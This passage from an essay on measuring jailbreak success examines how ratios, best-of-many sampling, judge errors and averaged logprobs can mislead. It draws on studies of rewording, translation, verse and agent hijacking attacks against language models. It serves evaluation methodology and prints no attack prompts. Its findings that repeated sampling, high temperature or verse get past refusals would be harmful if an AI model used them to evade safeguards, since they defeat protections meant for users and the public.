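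To check that the high estimates were not just errors, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary replies to each wording for a subset of 100 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of requests produced at least one harmful reply with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewording. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4 had the largest ratio, 6.2, but the smallest absolute change, 26 percentage points.

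### What "6-60×" leaves out

Angell and colleagues' comparison of greedy decoding with repeated sampling, described earlier, has a similar problem. They summarise the increase in the share of requests with at least one harmful reply as "6-60×".

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples | Ratio | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60 | 17.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46 | 72.4 points |
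| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40 | 62.3 points |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27 | 26.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6 | 82.9 points |

The 60-fold increase was for Olmo-3-7B, which failed on the smallest share of harmful requests in both tests. Llama-3.2-1B failed on the largest share in both, but its increase was only sixfold, the bottom of the "6-60×" range. Its baseline was 16.6%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 6.02, and a sixfold increase means it failed on almost every request.

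The 60-fold figure also depends on a single request, since 0.3% of the 313 requests is one. If greedy decoding had produced a harmful reply to one more request, the ratio would have been about 28, while the absolute change would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points.

The comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of replies. Including a single reply sampled at temperature 1 would have helped separate their effects. The number of replies can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

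### One attempt against the best of many

Angell and colleagues state how many replies they drew, so readers can interpret the increase. Published comparisons of jailbreaks are often less clear. They usually give an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is normally the share of requests for which the attack succeeds under some rule, and the rule may allow one attempt or hundreds. The name makes it easy to mistake the rate for the share of attempts that succeed.

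Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival on the same model, Llama 2 13B. The rival got one final reply per request, while their method drew eight replies at each of 49 decoding settings and kept the most promising of the 392. Under that rule, even a method with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed on 98% of requests.

Huang and colleagues concluded that some decoding settings made models more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting, using two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

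The two results are compatible because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. In an invented example with ten requests, two always succeed at a low temperature and the other eight never do, so the success rate is 20% for both one reply and the best of 49. At a high temperature, each request succeeds 20% of the time. The rate for one reply is still 20%, but almost every request succeeds at least once in 49 replies.

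Repeating a request can work nearly as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing each about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B, the best one succeeded on 88% of 160 requests, compared with 31% for the unchanged requests, which got one attempt each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unchanged request 50 times at a temperature of 2, 83% succeeded. The jailbreak's success rate is 2.8 times the original baseline but only 1.06 times the new one. The second ratio is rough because the two teams used different judges, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

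*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing unchanged requests both with a single attempt and with the same settings and number of replies as the attack. It also recommends reporting results for several numbers of attempts, because the ranking of methods can depend on the number chosen. In one of the paper's tests, a method that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, while a method that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with only one. When both could use up to five replies, the rates became 16% and 66%, respectively. The change also gave the rewriting method fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

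Choosing the best of many attacks is reasonable when real attackers would do the same, but its success rate should be measured on data that wasn't used to choose it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It considered 31 public methods for hijacking AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. It chose the best method for each model and type of attack on one set of scenarios, then measured that method's success rate on another. An attack that did well on the first set by luck would probably do worse on the second.

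### What counts as a success

The judge can matter as much as the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three models, using 50 requests and three judges:

- a keyword check, which counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success
- a classifier trained on people's preferences between replies
- the model Qwen3-30B, which scored replies for refusal, specificity and how convincing they were

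One of the jailbreaks translated requests into less common languages and allowed four replies per request. The table compares this jailbreak with one reply to each unchanged request, combining the results for all three models.

| Judge | Unchanged requests | Translated requests | Ratio | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 12.7% | 96.0% | 7.6 | 83.3 points |
| Trained classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% | 47 | 61.3 points |
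| Qwen3-30B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 0.33 | −5.3 points |

Depending on the judge, the jailbreak made success 47 times as likely or two-thirds less likely. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a reply passes the keyword check because it contains no refusal, but it doesn't help with the request.

In another experiment, they sent the 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. The keyword check found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3-30B for 50%. One of the researchers read replies and estimated about 42%, though without a formal standard for success. If a report said only that repetition "raised the success rate to 100%", that figure would therefore depend on the judge as much as on the model.

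A larger audit suggests that even judges designed for this purpose can be badly wrong. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the judge Granite flagged as harmful about 4.4% of four million replies from a small Qwen model to altered versions of harmful requests. Another judge, HarmBench, flagged about 0.3%. After labelling 500 of the replies by hand, the researchers estimated that 14% of the replies Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 labelled replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. The researchers call the measured rate on those requests a "judge floor" because it consisted almost entirely of false alarms.

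Missed cases may have been an even bigger problem. Both judges passed about 3.8 million replies as harmless. The researchers labelled 96 of these and found that 3 were harmful. At that rate, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful replies, compared with the roughly 29,000 they caught between them. The estimate of missed replies is very uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 40,000 to 340,000, but even the low end exceeds the number caught.

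Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model. The same could happen with replies to two different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each jailbreak.

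The requests used to test a jailbreak may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test compliance with OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. Models tend to answer harmless requests with or without a jailbreak, so including them raises the baseline and lowers the highest possible ratio. Including them also makes a high success rate look more alarming than it is.

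### An average increase that hides a fall

A report can use a good judge and equal numbers of attempts and still mislead by averaging logprobs across requests. Suppose a change to the prompt has these effects on two requests:

| | Without the change | With the change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| Second request | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean probability | 0.1 | 0.0500005 | 0.5 |

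The log-ratios are 13.82 and −0.69 nats. Their average is 6.56, which corresponds to a ratio of e^6.56, or about 707. A report using the geometric mean could accurately state that the change made harmful replies 707 times likelier "on average". But if users send the two requests equally often, the change halves the number of harmful replies.

The averaged log-ratio gives each request's proportional change equal weight, even if the request hardly ever produces a harmful reply. This can be useful for studying how a prompt affects a model. To find out how many harmful replies users will see, a researcher should instead average the probabilities, weighted by how often people send each request, before calculating a ratio or difference.

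Averaged logprobs also depend on how researchers treat extremely small values. A single zero probability makes the average minus infinity, so researchers often set a minimum. Angell and colleagues used a minimum of 10⁻⁶ in a chart comparing two estimation methods. That is reasonable for a chart, but in the example above the same minimum would raise the first request's baseline to 10⁻⁶ and erase its millionfold increase. The average ratio would then be 0.71, a fall of 29% instead of a 707-fold rise.

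### When a test finds nothing before or after

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a prompt has no effect because the behaviour never appears in a test, with or without the prompt. Suppose a researcher sends 300 requests once each, and a prompt raises the probability of a harmful reply to each one from one in a trillion to one in 1,000. That is a billionfold increase, but the test with the prompt has a 74% chance of finding no harmful replies. The report would then probably give the rate as 0% both with and without the prompt.

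When the probabilities before and after the prompt are both near zero, the absolute change is limited, here to about one percentage point, but the ratio can still be large. A chance of one in 1,000 per attempt is high enough for a determined user to succeed within a few thousand attempts.

When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B once, all three judges gave a success rate of 0%. After 100 attempts per request, the judge with the lowest count found successes for 25 of the 50. If each of those 25 requests had a 1% chance of success per reply, sending each one once would produce no successes 78% of the time.

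Tests of a model's abilities have the same weakness. Suppose a better prompt raises the chance that a model solves a difficult problem from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. A test with 100 attempts per prompt would almost certainly record no successes with either prompt, and the testers might conclude that elicitation had failed. But somebody with a program that checks the answers could make 10,000 attempts with the better prompt and have a 63% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Testers who report zero successes should therefore also report the number of attempts and an upper limit on the success rate.

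### A benchmark that reports both rates

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems by measuring a baseline alongside each attack. MLCommons is an industry group that develops standard tests for AI. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, to eight models with publicly available weights. They sent each request as written and again after altering it with known jailbreaks, using the same generation settings and judge.

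The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a ratio of 1.68. The report's main measure is the absolute change, 7.57 percentage points, which it calls the resilience gap. Results for five of the types of harm are below.

| Type of harm | Unchanged requests | With jailbreaks | Ratio | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 10.7 | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 4.9 | 14.20 points |
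| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 2.3 | 11.59 points |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 1.6 | 8.60 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | 0.87 | −2.64 points |

The two measures rank these five types in the same order because the rates with jailbreaks are fairly close together. A headline reporting a tenfold increase for violent crimes would still be imprecise. With 24 requests and eight models, the baseline of 1.56% represents three unsafe replies out of 192. If those replies were independent, the 95% interval for the baseline would run from about 0.3% to 4.5%. Uncertainty in the baseline alone would then allow a ratio anywhere from about 4 to 52, but an absolute change only from about 12 to 16 points.

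The overall average also hides large differences between models. The absolute change averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies with the jailbreaks than without them. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered requests, or that the judge may have misread their replies.

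The judge is the benchmark's main weakness. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe replies at that rate throughout the benchmark, the reported unsafe rates would be at least 37.9%. They are far lower, so the judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate in the main test than on the labelled replies. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues say that replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge than replies to ordinary requests, so some of the 7.57-point increase could come from additional false alarms.

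Some researchers have had difficulty reproducing others' success rates, which is another reason to state what counts as a success with every result. Some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require a reply that achieves the harmful aim.

### Published claims that give only a multiple

NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compares models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It gives both rates for a common jailbreak, with DeepSeek's most secure model responding to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models to 8%. For agent hijacking, it says only that agents based on the same DeepSeek model were "12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions, which doesn't show how often they did so.

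The jailbreak rates also differ by a factor of about 12, but readers can see that one was high and the other low. For hijacking, a factor of 12 could mean 96% against 8%, or 1.2% against 0.1%. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the hijacking multiple. Both results compare models rather than prompts, but the missing baseline causes the same problem.

Company announcements can mislead in a similar way. The security company Enkrypt AI stated in a press release that two models from the French company Mistral were "60 times more prone" than comparable models to produce text related to child sexual exploitation. It also stated that they were 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Euronews (2025) put the 60-fold figure in a headline but applied it to only one of the two models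 in the article. A ratio of 60 means the comparison models' rate was at most 1.7%. The Mistral rate could have been close to 100%, or it could have been 0.6% if the comparison rate was one in 10,000. Any such failure may be serious, but the two cases would need different responses.

A report can also give a multiple alone even when the full results are available. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 1,200 harmful requests on 25 models, first in prose and then as verse. In the abstract, they describe success rates "up to 18 times higher" for verse. In the introduction, they give "up to three times higher" across all providers, although their figures imply a ratio of nearly ten for one provider, Qwen.

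The 18-fold figure matches the result for one model, qwen3-max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. The second rate is 18.9 times the first, so the increase is 17.9 times the first rate. Across all 25 models, the rate rose from 8.08% to 43.07%, a ratio of 5.3. For claude-haiku-4.5, the rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%.

Ranking the models by ratio misleads about which ones the verse affected most. qwen3-max comes first by ratio but tenth by absolute change. gpt-oss-120b comes second by ratio, at 10.9, but nineteenth by absolute change, because its rate rose only from 0.82% to 8.94%. deepseek-chat-v3.1 had the largest absolute change, 67.9 percentage points, with a ratio of 8.7.

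In the same study, gpt-5-nano gave no unsafe replies to 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand, but its rate on the larger set of converted requests was 1.47%. The two sets differ in more than size, but the zero is misleading because 20 safe replies are compatible with an unsafe rate as high as 14%.

Later authors may repeat a multiple without the rates behind it. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) reports that the experiment produced success rates "up to 18 times higher" than prose, but omits the 2.93% rate and the fact that the figure describes one model of 25.

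### One claim rewritten

CONSORT's rule for medical trials, to report both effects with intervals, works equally well here. The claim about verse could read:

Putting harmful requests into verse raised qwen3-max's share of unsafe replies from 2.9% to 55.4%. The absolute change was 52.5 percentage points (95% interval 49.5 to 55.5), and the ratio was 18.9 (13.6 to 26.3), the largest of the 25 models tested. The researchers sent about 1,200 requests in each form, once each, and counted a reply as unsafe if at least two of three judge models labelled it unsafe. They used the same sampling settings for every model and kept each provider's default safety settings. Across all 25 models, the share rose from 8.1% to 43.1%, an absolute change of 35.0 points and a ratio of 5.3.

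The intervals come from the approximate counts, 35 unsafe replies to prose and 665 to verse. For the ratio, the usual method finds the standard error of its natural logarithm:

standard error = √(1/35 − 1/1,200 + 1/665 − 1/1,200), or about 0.17

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 13.6 to 26.3, calculated by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the logarithmic scale and converting back. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 35 unsafe replies to prose. If only three replies to prose had been unsafe and the number for verse had stayed the same, the ratio would have been about 220, with an interval from roughly 70 to 690.

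These intervals treat the prose and verse results as independent, although both sets contain the same requests. They also don't account for the judges' mistakes or for picking the model with the largest ratio out of 25. A new test of qwen3-max could therefore give a ratio outside the interval more often than one time in 20.

The statement still lacks the temperature, because Bisconti and colleagues' description of their evaluation says only that the sampling settings were fixed across models. It also covers just one reply per request. Someone who sent each request 100 times might succeed with many more of them in both prose and verse, which would raise both rates and probably shrink the ratio.
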